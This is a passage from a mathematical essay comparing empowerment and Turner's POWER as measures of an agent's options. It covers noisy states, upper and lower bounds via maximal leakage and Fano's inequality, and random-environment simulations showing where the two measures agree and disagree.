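Process empowerment also counts influence that the agent doesn't have. Suppose we rewire the machine so that red always leads to A and green always leads to B, whatever the agent presses. The agent has no control, but the light still predicts the final place perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the effect of observed noise. They describe a stricter version that would count only the effect of the actions, but don't yet have an equally convenient algorithm for it.

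The table shows the scores over two steps. Capacities are in bits, and POWER is calculated for uniform independent rewards. In the last row, the light alone determines where the agent ends up.

| | Endpoint, open-loop | Trajectory, open-loop | Directed information | Process empowerment | POWER, γ = 1/2 | POWER, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First traveller | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.617 | 0.667 |
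| Second traveller | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| House | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.611 | 0.583 |
| First flat | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Light and buttons | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| Light decides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

### Disagreements that remain

Directed information handles every case that Turner and colleagues raise against empowerment, but it creates new disagreements with POWER. The table already shows one. The second traveller has one more bit of directed information than the first at any horizon of two steps or more, even if the agent is so patient that the day on the road has no value to it. At γ = 1 the travellers have equal POWER, and they also have equal endpoint empowerment, the version we set out to repair.

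Directed information and POWER can also rank two people in opposite orders. The second traveller has four possible trajectories, while someone who can choose among three permanent rooms has three, so directed information is 2 bits for the traveller and 1.58 bits for the person with three rooms. POWER is lower for the traveller, at 2/3 at every discount rate, than for the person with three rooms, at 3/4. Endpoint empowerment is also lower for the traveller, at 1 bit compared with 1.58.

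This is because the four trajectories overlap. Two use the coast road and two end at the port, so their total rewards tend to rise and fall together. The best of four overlapping trajectories is worth less than the best of four independent ones, but the capacity is the same in both cases because all four trajectories are distinguishable.

Longer horizons make the problem worse. An agent that can move freely between two flats gains one bit of empowerment with every step. After ten steps its empowerment is 10 bits, the same as that of an agent with a choice of 1,024 permanent rooms. POWER is 0.667 for the first agent and 0.999 for the second. Nearly all of the first agent's trajectories move back and forth between the flats, so they are dominated.

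Turner and colleagues' suggestion refers to trajectories produced by stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state. This leaves only three trajectories from the first flat: stay, move once, or alternate for ever. With three flats and moves allowed between any two, there are eleven. An agent that chooses once among eight permanent rooms has only eight trajectories but higher POWER, 8/9 compared with 3/4 for the three flats. Only three of the eleven trajectories are undominated, one for each flat.

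Whether the other trajectories are real options depends on what the agent might want. POWER assigns rewards to states, so if the states are only places, no goal can depend on the order the agent visits them in. But people do have such goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of eating an apple after finishing a coffee, and note that this goal fits the usual framework if each state also records how the agent got there.

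If each of the second traveller's four journeys has its own independent reward, which the traveller keeps receiving after arriving, the traveller's POWER at γ = 1 rises from 2/3 to 4/5. The person with three rooms still has 3/4, so POWER now ranks the two people in the same order as directed information does.

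## How does noise make the two disagree?

When an agent acts only once, timing and feedback can't make POWER and empowerment disagree, but noise still can. The examples Turner and colleagues use against empowerment contain no noise, so we need a new pair of states to show this.

There are two outcomes, A and B, and two actions. At state X, action 1 always leads to A, while action 2 leads to A or B with equal probability. At state Y, action 1 leads to A 80 per cent of the time, and action 2 leads to B 80 per cent of the time.

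X offers the same safe and risky actions as the earlier example, so its capacity is 0.322 bits. Y is a binary channel that flips one signal in five, so its capacity is 1 − H(0.2) = 0.278 bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Empowerment therefore ranks X above Y.

For POWER, let x and y be the rewards of A and B, and let δ be the difference between the two actions' chances of producing A. The expected rewards of the two actions differ by δ|x − y|, so the better action earns half of that more than the average of the two. With uniform independent rewards, the average of the two actions is worth 1/2 and |x − y| averages 1/3, which gives

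POWER = 1/2 + δ/6.

| | Chance of A, action 1 | Chance of A, action 2 | δ | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.583 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.278 | 0.600 |

If the rewards for A and B differ by g, an agent that prefers A does better by 0.2g at X, where it is sure to get A, and an agent that prefers B does better by 0.3g at Y. Both kinds of agent are equally common under these rewards, so POWER ranks Y above X.

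The two measures rank X and Y differently only when the actions at Y succeed between 75 and about 82 per cent of the time. Below that range, X would score higher on both measures, and above it, Y would.

### What an observer learns from B

At X, an observer who sees only the outcome can tell from outcome B that the agent took action 2, because no other action can produce it. At Y, more than one action can produce each outcome, so the observer can never be certain which one the agent took.

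Under the mix that achieves capacity at X, the agent takes action 2 with probability 0.4, so the observer starts with 0.971 bits of uncertainty. One time in five the outcome is B, which removes all of it. The rest of the time the outcome is A, which removes only 0.160 bits, so the average reduction is 0.322 bits. At Y the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and either outcome removes 0.278 bits.

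An outcome that proves which action the agent took is very useful when the agent can repeat its signal, even if that outcome appears only some of the time. Suppose the agent sends a yes-or-no message, with both answers equally likely, by repeating action 1 for yes and action 2 for no. At X, B proves that the answer is no, so the observer is wrong only if the answer is no and B never appears. At Y, the observer has to go by whichever outcome is more frequent.

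| Number of uses | Error rate at X | Error rate at Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 5.8% |

With a single use, the message is more likely to get through from Y, which matches the order of POWER, but with two or more uses it is more likely to get through from X. Capacity describes what codes can achieve over many uses, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also point out, so it ranks X higher. POWER describes an agent that gets only one outcome. If that agent wanted B and got A, it gains nothing from the fact that B would have proved which action it took.

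The advantage of X doesn't depend on finding the best mix of actions. Choosing each action at X with equal probability gives 0.311 bits, still more than the 0.278 bits at Y.

Empowerment ranks X above Y only when reaching B is almost perfect proof that action 1 was not taken. If action 1 at X leads to B by mistake 1 per cent of the time, the empowerment of X falls from 0.322 to 0.286 bits. At 2 per cent it falls to 0.261 bits, which puts X below Y. The same 2 per cent error lowers the POWER of X by only 0.003, from 0.583 to 0.580. An analyst who estimates these probabilities from data would therefore need to know whether an event is rare or impossible before trusting the empowerment ranking.

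### Weak control

The two measures also treat weak control differently. Suppose the noise is symmetric, as at Y, and each action produces its own outcome with probability (1 + δ)/2. The agent's POWER is then 1/2 + δ/6, compared with 1/2 for an agent with no choice, so the option value is δ/6. This is proportional to δ, so an agent with a tenth of the control has a tenth of the option value.

Empowerment is 1 − H((1 + δ)/2). The entropy of a coin is highest when the coin is fair, and the curve is flat at the top, so a small bias lowers it by an amount that depends on the square of the bias. For small δ,

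empowerment ≈ δ²/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72δ².

An agent with a tenth of the control therefore has less than a hundredth of the empowerment.

The loss is linear for POWER and quadratic for empowerment, and a coin bet shows why. Suppose one coin lands heads 50.5 per cent of the time and another 49.5 per cent. Someone who knows which coin is being tossed and bets at even odds earns 1 per cent of the stake on average. Someone who doesn't know needs about 40,000 tosses to be 98 per cent sure which coin it is. Halving the bias halves the average profit but quadruples the number of tosses needed, because each toss provides a quarter as much evidence. POWER behaves like the profit, and empowerment like the evidence from each toss.

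At a state like X, where one action has a certain result, empowerment falls more slowly. If action 1 always leads to A and action 2 leads to B with probability δ, the capacity is

log₂ [1 + δ(1 − δ)^((1−δ)/δ)],

which is about 0.53δ when δ is small. The state's POWER is again 1/2 + δ/6.

| δ | POWER gain | Empowerment, symmetric noise | Empowerment, action 1 certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 1 |
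| 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.531 | 0.618 |
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.278 | 0.407 |
| 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.114 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.0072 | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 0.0017 | 0.00007 | 0.0053 |

The two states in each row have exactly the same POWER. At δ = 0.1, the state with an action whose outcome is certain has more than seven times as much empowerment as the state with symmetric noise. X can have more empowerment than Y despite a smaller δ because noise affects only one of X's actions.

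The difference between linear and quadratic loss also appears with more than two outcomes. Suppose an agent has four actions, each with its own target. With probability k an action reaches its target, and otherwise the agent lands on one of the four targets at random. With uniform independent rewards, control raises POWER by 0.3k. At k = 0.1 the agent keeps a tenth of the gain it would have with full control, but only about a hundredth of the empowerment, 0.020 bits out of 2. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar environment with four targets. It proves that the information carried by an agent's skills sets a lower bound on the reward the agent can expect from choosing the best skill once it knows the goal. In the tests, the expected reward was far above this bound when actions only weakly favored their targets, and the gap narrowed as control increased.

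These differences can affect an agent's choices. Suppose it can go to Y for certain, or take a gamble that leads either to a state with full control over A and B or to a state with no choice. If A, B and the state with no choice all have the same average reward, an agent that maximises expected POWER takes the gamble only when the chance of full control is above 60 per cent. An agent that maximises expected empowerment takes it whenever the chance is above 27.8 per cent, so at even odds it would give up the fairly reliable choice it has at Y.

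### No reward distribution restores the order

So far we have mostly assumed uniform independent rewards. Among states whose outcomes are certain, a different reward distribution, such as Gumbel, can make POWER match empowerment exactly. With noise, no reward distribution can make the two match, or even rank states in the same order.

Let the rewards of A and B follow any joint distribution with finite averages μ_A and μ_B, and let m be the average of the two actions' chances of producing A. The earlier calculation then gives

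POWER = m·μ_A + (1 − m)·μ_B + (δ/2)·E|x − y|.

The agent never leaves state A or state B once it is there, so both have zero empowerment. Their POWER is the average reward in each state, μ_A and μ_B. POWER can therefore rank the states in the same order as empowerment only if μ_A and μ_B are equal.

If they are equal, m drops out of the formula, and POWER depends only on δ. Since δ is larger at Y, POWER is higher at Y than at X, unless A and B are always worth the same, in which case all the states tie. Either way, POWER doesn't rank X above Y, whereas empowerment does. This proves that no distribution over state rewards works.

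Requiring the two dead ends to have equal average value may be too strict. Without that requirement, X can have higher POWER than Y. For example, if the goal is A 65 per cent of the time and B otherwise, POWER is 0.825 at X and 0.8 at Y. But X has higher POWER only because it makes A easy to reach. In a mirror-image state, X′, action 1 always leads to B and action 2 leads to A or B with equal probability. Its empowerment is also 0.322 bits, but its POWER under these goals is only 0.675.

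No reward distribution can put both X and X′ above Y. Their average POWER is

(μ_A + μ_B)/2 + 0.25·E|x − y|,

and the POWER of Y is the same expression with 0.3 in place of 0.25. If A and B ever differ in reward, at least one of X and X′ must score below Y. This version of the argument doesn't rely on ties at all.

Both versions apply to goals about a single outcome. If the agent instead acts twice and earns a reward for getting a yes-or-no message across, it succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time from X and 80 per cent from Y, so X becomes better. This reward depends on both outcomes, so each final state would have to record the pair. That would be a different decision problem, with four outcomes instead of two.

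### Length and divergence

With two outcomes, A and B, every distribution can be drawn as a point on a line from 0 to 1 that shows the chance of A. The menu at X runs from 0.5 to 1, and the menu at Y runs from 0.2 to 0.8. When A and B have the same average reward, POWER depends only on the menu's length, which is 0.5 at X and 0.6 at Y, and not on its position along the line.

Empowerment is the menu's radius in Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured from the best reference point. For Y, that point is 0.5, and each end of the menu is 0.3 away, at a divergence of 0.278 bits. For X, the best reference point is 0.8. The upper end is 0.2 away and the lower end is 0.3 away, but both are at a divergence of 0.322 bits because divergence grows faster near the ends of the line, where one outcome becomes nearly impossible. Sliding Y's menu up to run from 0.4 to 1 would leave its POWER at 0.600 but raise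 its empowerment from 0.278 to 0.407 bits.

With three outcomes, the distributions fill a triangle, and each corner is a distribution in which one outcome is certain. A reward function defines a direction across the triangle, and an item on the menu is worth more the further it lies in that direction. POWER averages the value of the best item over randomly drawn reward functions.

If the rewards are uniform and independent, replacing every reward r with 1 − r gives an equally likely reward function that points the opposite way. We can therefore pair up opposite directions. Let the width of a menu in one direction be the gap between the expected rewards of its best and worst items. Then

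POWER = 1/2 + half the average width.

At X, the average width is 0.5 × 1/3, which gives 0.583 again. The same picture applies when the agent acts many times, with the set of visit distributions replacing the menu of outcomes, because Turner and colleagues define POWER as the average maximum of a linear function over that set.

Ji and colleagues do the same for empowerment. Their agent chooses among skills, which are policies that can respond to the current state, and they measure the state it occupies at a random later time. The resulting capacity is the radius, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the set of state distributions the agent can produce from its starting point. They measure the agent's ability to adapt to a new goal by the Gaussian width of its skills, which is the average reach when rewards are drawn from normal distributions. Their theorem gives a lower bound on this width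 in terms of information, but they stress that the bound doesn't guarantee that capacity and width give the same ranking.

Ji and colleagues compare two starting states to show that the rankings can differ. In the first, the agent can reach either of two targets with certainty. In the second, it can aim for any of three targets, but each action reaches its own target only 77 per cent of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has about 0.57 bits, but they say the second gives the agent a higher expected reward.

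That reversal comes from how they scale the rewards. They make the variance of each reward proportional to the number of targets, so rewards vary more for the agent with three targets. On their scale, the expected best reward is about 0.95 with three targets and 0.80 with two. If every target's reward has a standard deviation of 1, the expected best rewards become 0.550 and 0.564, so the state with two targets scores higher on both measures. With uniform independent rewards, it also has slightly higher POWER, at 0.667 against 0.663.

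A small change to the example produces a reversal without the scaling. If the actions aimed at three targets succeed 80 per cent of the time, POWER is 0.675 for the three targets and 0.667 for the sure choice between two, while empowerment is 0.66 bits for the three and 1 bit for the two. An extra target offsets much more noise in POWER than in empowerment. The measures disagree until the success rate reaches nearly 90 per cent. This disagreement is easier to find than the one between X and Y, because it doesn't require one action to be more reliable than another.

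### Which policies does information find?

Eysenbach and colleagues used the same geometry to work out which skills an agent learns when it practises without a reward. The learned skills are the policies with nonzero probability in the capacity-achieving mix.

Each policy corresponds to a point in the set of achievable state distributions, which has flat sides and corners (its extreme points). Every reward function has an optimal policy at some corner, and every corner is optimal for some reward function. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that skills learned by maximising information always lie at corners. If a skill lay anywhere else, the agent could increase the information by moving that skill's probability to the corners around it. Each learned skill is therefore optimal for at least one reward function.

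But many corners may have no skill. As in any capacity-achieving mix, all the skills lie at the same divergence from the average distribution, and closer corners get a probability of zero. Eysenbach and colleagues use this to bound the number of skills. In an environment with N states, it takes N numbers to describe the average distribution and the common divergence. Each skill adds an equation that these numbers must satisfy, and N equations normally determine them all. The agent therefore learns at most N distinct skills, unless additional corners happen to lie at the same divergence. In one of their examples with three states, it learns only two.

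There can be as many corners as deterministic policies. With two actions and 20 states, that is about a million, as counted earlier, but the agent would learn at most 20 skills. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that an agent that adapts to a new task by picking the best of its skills will fall short of the optimum for many reward functions.

The vending machine is a small example of this. Its third button, which usually delivers a token, is a corner, but it lies too close to the centre to add any empowerment. Suppose the agent wants one of the two prizes or a token, each with probability one third. Without the third button, it gets what it wants half of the time whichever it wants, so its POWER is 0.5. With the button, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time when it wants a token, which raises its POWER to 0.6. An agent that had learned only the two information-maximising skills would never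 press the third button, even when it wanted a token.

Eysenbach and colleagues checked two possible repairs, and neither finds every corner:

- The agent can maximise information about its actions as well as its states. This may produce more skills, but in an example with three states and six corners, the skills still covered only three of the corners.
- The agent can learn the best policy for each goal that rewards a single action in a single state. In another example with three states, the reward covered two of the states, and the agent could earn it by staying in either one. None of the policies learned from single goals did this.

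They knew of no practical algorithm that finds a policy for every corner. Their proofs also assume that an agent can represent any policy. They note that real skill-learning systems can't, which may change the shape of the set.

An algorithm that found every corner would help an agent at the vending machine, but it wouldn't change the ranking of X and Y. Each of those menus has only two corners, and the information-maximising mix already uses both.

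## How far apart can the two be, and how often do they agree?

No reward distribution makes POWER rank noisy states exactly as empowerment does. But with single-goal rewards, where one outcome picked at random is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, the value of each measure limits the values the other can take.

In the one-step setting, an agent that knows its goal takes the action most likely to produce it. If there are K outcomes, POWER is therefore the average, over outcomes, of the best probability that any action gives that outcome. Multiplying by K gives the sum of those best probabilities:

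K × POWER = Z = Σₛ maxₐ p(s | a).

At state X, the agent can get A for certain but B with probability at most 0.5, so Z = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. At state Y, it can get either outcome with probability 0.8, so Z = 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Single-goal POWER is 0.75 at X and 0.8 at Y, so Y ranks higher, as it does under uniform rewards. In general, Z is 1 when the agent has no influence and K when it can get any of the K outcomes for certain.

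### An upper bound

Empowerment is never more than log₂ Z bits. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, prove this, and the centre and radius of a menu give a short version of the argument. The largest divergence of any action from any reference distribution is an upper bound on capacity, so it is enough to find one good reference. Heitzig and Potham take each outcome's best probability and divide by Z, so that the results add up to 1:

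q(s) = maxₐ p(s | a) / Z.

The divergence of action a from q is Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) × Z / maxₐ′ p(s | a′)]. Since p(s | a) is never greater than maxₐ′ p(s | a′), the expression inside the logarithm is at most Z. The divergence is an average of these logarithms, so it is at most log₂ Z.

If every action has only one possible outcome and the agent can reach n outcomes, Z = n and empowerment is log₂ n, so empowerment equals the bound, log₂ Z. They can also be equal when there is noise. Suppose an agent can choose between two coin tosses, one between tea and coffee and the other between cake and fruit. The highest probability the agent can give each of the four outcomes is 1/2, so Z = 2 and the bound is 1 bit. Empowerment is also 1 bit, because the outcome always reveals which toss the agent chose.

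The proof also works for empowerment over n steps if we treat each fixed sequence of actions as one action and each state at step n as a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham only conjecture similar inequalities for versions of empowerment that add up information step by step.

### A power metric that rewards reliability

Heitzig and Potham were designing an objective for an AI system that would increase people's power without guessing what they want. Their metric of a person's power is

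log₂ Σ (probability of attaining the goal)^ζ,

where the sum runs over possible goals. If each outcome is a goal, the person always chooses the best action and ζ = 1, this is exactly log₂ Z, the logarithm of K times single-goal POWER.

They recommend a ζ above 1, however, because at ζ = 1 a choice between two coin tosses counts as much as a choice between two certain outcomes. Single-goal POWER and empowerment also give the two choices equal values. With uniform rewards, POWER is higher for the choice between certain outcomes (0.667 against 0.617), because a coin toss between two prizes averages the better one with the worse one.

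Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formula from a list of axioms. One axiom requires power to rise when some probability moves from a goal that is harder to attain to one that is easier. For example, changing the best probabilities at Y from 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.7 should increase power. This change leaves Z at 1.6, but at ζ = 2 the sum of the squared probabilities rises from 1.28 to 1.30. The axiom therefore rules out ζ = 1, where the metric matches single-goal POWER. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 as a natural choice.

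A preference for reliability favours X, where one outcome is certain. At ζ = 2 the metric still ranks Y first, but only by 0.356 bits to 0.322. When ζ is above about 2.25, the metric ranks X first, as empowerment does.

For ζ above 1, the metric is no longer an upper bound on ordinary empowerment. Heitzig and Potham show that it is an upper bound on a version with a penalty for noise, the largest value of

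I − (ζ − 1) × H(outcome | action).

At ζ = 2 this is 0.087 bits at X and −0.444 bits at Y, so the penalty widens empowerment's preference for X.

The upper bound also depends on the person making no mistakes. If someone has two buttons whose results are certain but presses the wrong one a fifth of the time, the metric at ζ = 1 falls to log₂ 1.6 = 0.678 bits, while empowerment stays at 1 bit. In Heitzig and Potham's model of human error, adding options can even reduce a person's power, because mistakes become more common. If ζ = 2 and a person would choose correctly from six options about 60 per cent of the time, offering six gives them the most power.

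### The same sum in computer security

Researchers in computer security arrived at Z from a different problem. When someone types over an encrypted connection, an eavesdropper can't read the keys but can measure the time between them, which may help the eavesdropper guess a password. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) measure how many times more likely a correct guess becomes after such an observation. They consider every function of the secret that the eavesdropper might want to guess and take the largest of these factors. Its logarithm is called the maximal leakage, and they prove that it equals log₂ Z, with the secret in place of the action and the observation in place of the outcome.

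To see why the same sum appears, suppose an observer guesses which of m equally likely actions an agent took. For each outcome, the best guess is the action most likely to produce it, so the observer is right with probability Z/m, compared with 1/m without seeing the outcome. An agent that learns its goal before acting succeeds with probability Z/K, compared with 1/K if it has to act first. Both chances increase by a factor of Z. At X, the observer's chance rises from 50 to 75 per cent, which agrees with the 25 per cent error rate we found for a single use.

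Issa and colleagues also show that maximal leakage is never less than the mutual information. Maximal leakage doesn't depend on how often the sender uses each input, as long as every input is possible, so it is also never less than the capacity, which again gives the upper bound on empowerment. They interpret Shannon capacity as the largest increase in guessing probability, counting only functions of the input that an observer can reconstruct reliably. Capacity therefore leaves out many of the lucky single guesses that Z includes.

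Mutual information and the chance of guessing a secret can disagree badly, as in an example from Geoffrey Smith. Suppose a password has 64 random bits. One program prints the whole password if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints 1. Another always prints the first nine bits. The mutual information between the password and the output is 8.17 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second. But an eavesdropper who sees the output can guess the password at least one time in eight with the first program, and only one time in 2⁵⁵ with the second.

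This example assumes that all passwords are equally likely, so it doesn't show a disagreement between POWER and empowerment. If we instead choose the mix of passwords that sends the most information, as empowerment does with actions, the first program has a capacity of about 61 bits and the second still has 9. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) credits Smith with the result that capacity and maximal leakage are equal for deterministic programs whose only input is the secret. The two capacities can differ only when there is noise, as they do at X and Y.

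Maximal leakage also covers payoffs other than a correct guess. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes the "miracle" theorem, which states that an observation can't multiply an eavesdropper's expected gain by more than Z, whatever the gains from different guesses. A similar limit applies to POWER. If rewards are never negative and every outcome has the same average reward, learning the goal before acting multiplies the expected reward by at most Z, because the agent has to choose one action for all outcomes, while Z is calculated using the best action for each outcome separately. With uniform rewards, the factor is 1.17 at X and 1.2 at Y, well below the limits of 1.5 and 1.6, but single-goal rewards reach the limit.

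### From one measure to the other

Information theory has a family of quantities that runs from mutual information to maximal leakage. Sibson's mutual information of order α is

(α/(α−1)) × log₂ Σₛ [Σₐ p(a) p(s | a)^α]^(1/α).

*A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) states that the family includes Shannon's mutual information at order 1 and approaches maximal leakage as the order goes to infinity. The largest value over all mixes of actions is empowerment at order 1 and log(K × single-goal POWER) at infinite order. Higher orders give more weight to the actions most likely to produce each outcome.

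Within this family, the ranking of X and Y switches at an order of about 1.55. At order 1, X leads by 0.322 bits to 0.278. At order 2, Y leads by log₂ 1.36 = 0.444 bits to log₂ (4/3) = 0.415. *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) reports that the capacities at intermediate orders also correspond to a family of leakage measures, for other kinds of eavesdropper.

### A lower bound

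Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound on empowerment by asking how much an observer could learn about someone's goal. They call this quantity goal revelation, and it is the mutual information between the goal and what happens when the person pursues it. In the one-step setting with single-goal rewards, their argument has five steps:

1. Pick one of the K outcomes at random as the goal, and let the agent take the action most likely to produce it.
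2. Let an observer see the outcome and guess that it was the goal. The guess is right whenever the agent succeeds, which has probability c = Z/K, the single-goal POWER.
3. Ask how much the observer still doesn't know. Finding out whether the guess was wrong takes H(1 − c) bits on average. If it was wrong, K − 1 goals remain, and identifying the right one takes at most log₂ (K − 1) further bits. This is Fano's inequality.
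4. Subtract this remaining uncertainty from the log₂ K bits that the observer lacked at the start. Goal revelation is therefore at least log₂ K − H(1 − c) − (1 − c) log₂ (K − 1).
5. Note that the goal affects the outcome only through the action. The outcome can't reveal more about the goal than it reveals about the action, and that is at most the capacity.

The lower bound equals the divergence of a coin that lands heads with probability c from one that lands heads with probability 1/K. So it measures how clearly the agent's success rate differs from chance.

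If the agent acts repeatedly and can respond to what happens, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information in the last step.

The table shows both bounds for X and Y, in bits except for POWER.

| | Single-goal POWER | Lower bound | Goal revelation | Empowerment | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.322 | 0.585 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.678 |

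The lower bound, goal revelation and empowerment are all equal at Y because the two actions are equally reliable and the best mix uses them equally often. At X, goal revelation is slightly below empowerment because an agent with random goals takes each action half of the time, while the best mix takes the safe action 60 per cent of the time. The gap at X between the lower bound (0.189 bits) and goal revelation (0.311 bits) is larger because the bound comes from Fano's inequality, which uses only the overall error rate of 25 per cent and does not account for outcome B being conclusive at X while A is not.

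Both bounds on empowerment are higher at Y than at X, but the two ranges overlap, so empowerment can still be higher at X. For two states with two outcomes each, the bounds show which state has more empowerment only if their POWER differs enough. For example, if one state has a single-goal POWER of 0.75, its empowerment is at most 0.585 bits. The other state is certain to have more empowerment only if its single-goal POWER is above about 0.916.

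### How wide can the gap be?

With more outcomes, the range can be much wider. Suppose there are 32 outcomes. One agent can reach any of four outcomes with certainty and none of the others. Another has 32 actions, each with a different target outcome, which it reaches with probability 1/8. Otherwise, the action leads to one of the other 31 outcomes at random. Z is 4 for both agents, so both have a single-goal POWER of 0.125. The first has 2 bits of empowerment, which is the upper bound, and the second has about 0.12 bits, which is the lower bound.

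If the second agent's success rate rises to 13 per cent, POWER ranks it above the first, although it has only a fifteenth of the first agent's empowerment. With 1,000 outcomes, an agent that can reach any of four with certainty still has 2 bits of empowerment, while one that can aim at all 1,000 with a success rate of 0.4 per cent has the same single-goal POWER but less than 0.004 bits. The ratio of empowerment between two states with equal single-goal POWER can therefore be arbitrarily large.

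This disagreement depends on the rewards. With uniform rewards and 32 outcomes, POWER is 0.80 for the agent with four certain outcomes and about 0.55 for the one with weak control over all 32, so it ranks the two agents in the same order as empowerment does. As with the gamble on 32 outcomes, having many options is worth more when good outcomes are rare.

### A test in random environments

These examples were chosen to make the measures disagree, so they don't show how common disagreement is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how often it occurs in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person has eight actions and there are five outcomes, each a possible goal. They drew each action's outcome probabilities at random, with every distribution over the five outcomes equally likely, and assumed that the person always takes the best action for the goal.

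The lower bound increases whenever c does, so in this simulation it ranks states exactly as single-goal POWER does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't make this connection, but it means their comparison of empowerment with the lower bound is also a comparison with POWER.

The paper is a recent preprint. Its authors disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, did the derivations, wrote the code and drafted the text under one author's direction, and that Google's Gemini and other instances of Claude then looked for errors. The authors take full responsibility for the result. The bounds are easy to verify by hand, as the calculations for X and Y show. Checking the simulation requires a computer, and the authors have published the code and the random seed.

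We can check one of the simulation's averages without running it. For a given outcome, the chance that one action gives it a probability above x is (1 − x)⁴. The best of eight actions then gives that outcome an average probability of

1 − (1/1.25) × (2/2.25) × … × (8/8.25) ≈ 0.471.

This is also the average single-goal POWER. The average of Z is five times as large, about 2.36, and its base-2 logarithm is 1.236 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report an average of 1.228 bits for log₂ Z. Their figure should be slightly lower than ours because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average.

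The average lower bound was 0.274 bits, average goal revelation was 0.497 bits, and average empowerment was 0.585 bits, less than half of the average upper bound. The measures were in the expected order in all 50,000 states.

The observer was still missing, on average, about 1.83 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify one of five goals. Noise accounted for 1.687 of the missing bits, because different actions often led to the same outcome. The other 0.138 bits were missing because two goals had the same best action in about a third of the states, so the person behaved identically there when pursuing either.

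Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if agreements and disagreements are equally common. The average τ within an environment was 0.581 between empowerment and the lower bound. If we ignore ties, empowerment and single-goal POWER agreed on about 79 per cent of pairs and disagreed on the other 21 per cent.

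Goal revelation lies between empowerment and the lower bound, and agreed better with each of them than they did with each other. Its agreement was 0.751 with empowerment and 0.619 with the lower bound. Goal revelation and empowerment had the same best state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and goal revelation and the lower bound did in 41.8 per cent. A random choice among 50 states would match 2 per cent of the time. On average, the state with the highest lower bound was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. An agent looking for a good state would therefore often do well with either measure, even when the two have different best states.

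Ruiz-Serra and colleagues repeated the test with other settings, using 300 environments for each, but they compared only neighbouring pairs of measures, so their results don't show how the agreement between empowerment and POWER itself would change. The concentration parameter controls how predictable the outcomes of actions are. At 0.2 most actions lead mainly to one or two outcomes, and at 5 most spread their probability fairly evenly across outcomes.

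| Setting | τ, empowerment and goal revelation | τ, goal revelation and lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original: five outcomes, eight actions, concentration 1 | 0.754 | 0.617 |
| Three outcomes and four actions | 0.863 | 0.693 |
| Eight outcomes and twelve actions | 0.700 | 0.556 |
| More predictable actions (concentration 0.2) | 0.809 | 0.715 |
| Less predictable actions (concentration 5) | 0.746 | 0.569 |

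The two measures agreed less as the numbers of outcomes and actions increased together, and more when the results of actions were more predictable. The effect of predictability fits the fact that the measures agree perfectly when every action's result is certain.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that their set-up favours agreement. Every outcome is a possible goal, so the person can't gain empowerment from differences that no goal depends on, such as the positions of useless switches. Each goal is matched to its own outcome, which excludes an interface that reliably delivers the wrong one. Relaxing either condition could remove the agreement between the measures it affects. The 79 per cent figure is also specific to single-goal rewards and a single action, and random tables of probabilities lack the walls, distances and dead ends that shape both measures in a maze.

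## What if outcomes look alike, or nobody cares how they differ?

In the random environments, the agent could see every outcome, and each outcome was a separate possible goal. In most real situations, some differences between outcomes are invisible to the agent, some arise by chance, and some matter to nobody. POWER and empowerment treat these differences differently, so they can disagree even when the agent acts only once and each action has only one possible result.

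### Rooms that look the same

Suppose an agent can enter any of four rooms and then stays there. Two rooms are red and two are blue, and the agent's only sensor detects colour. The sensor can give only two readings, so empowerment is 1 bit. It would be 2 bits if the agent could tell all four rooms apart. POWER does not depend on the sensor. If each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, POWER is the expected maximum of the four draws, 0.80.

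Another agent can enter any of three rooms, each with its own colour. It has more empowerment than the first agent but less POWER.

| | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, reward depends on room | POWER, reward depends on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, two colours | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| Three rooms, three colours | 1.58 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

If rewards depend only on colour, the first agent has only two distinct rewards to choose between. Its POWER falls to 2/3, and the two measures again rank the agents in the same order.

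The appropriate reward distribution depends on what the sensor misses. If the two red rooms differ only in the serial number of a light fitting, few goals would depend on which one the agent enters. But if one of them is full of carbon monoxide, which people can't see or smell, the difference matters a great deal to them.

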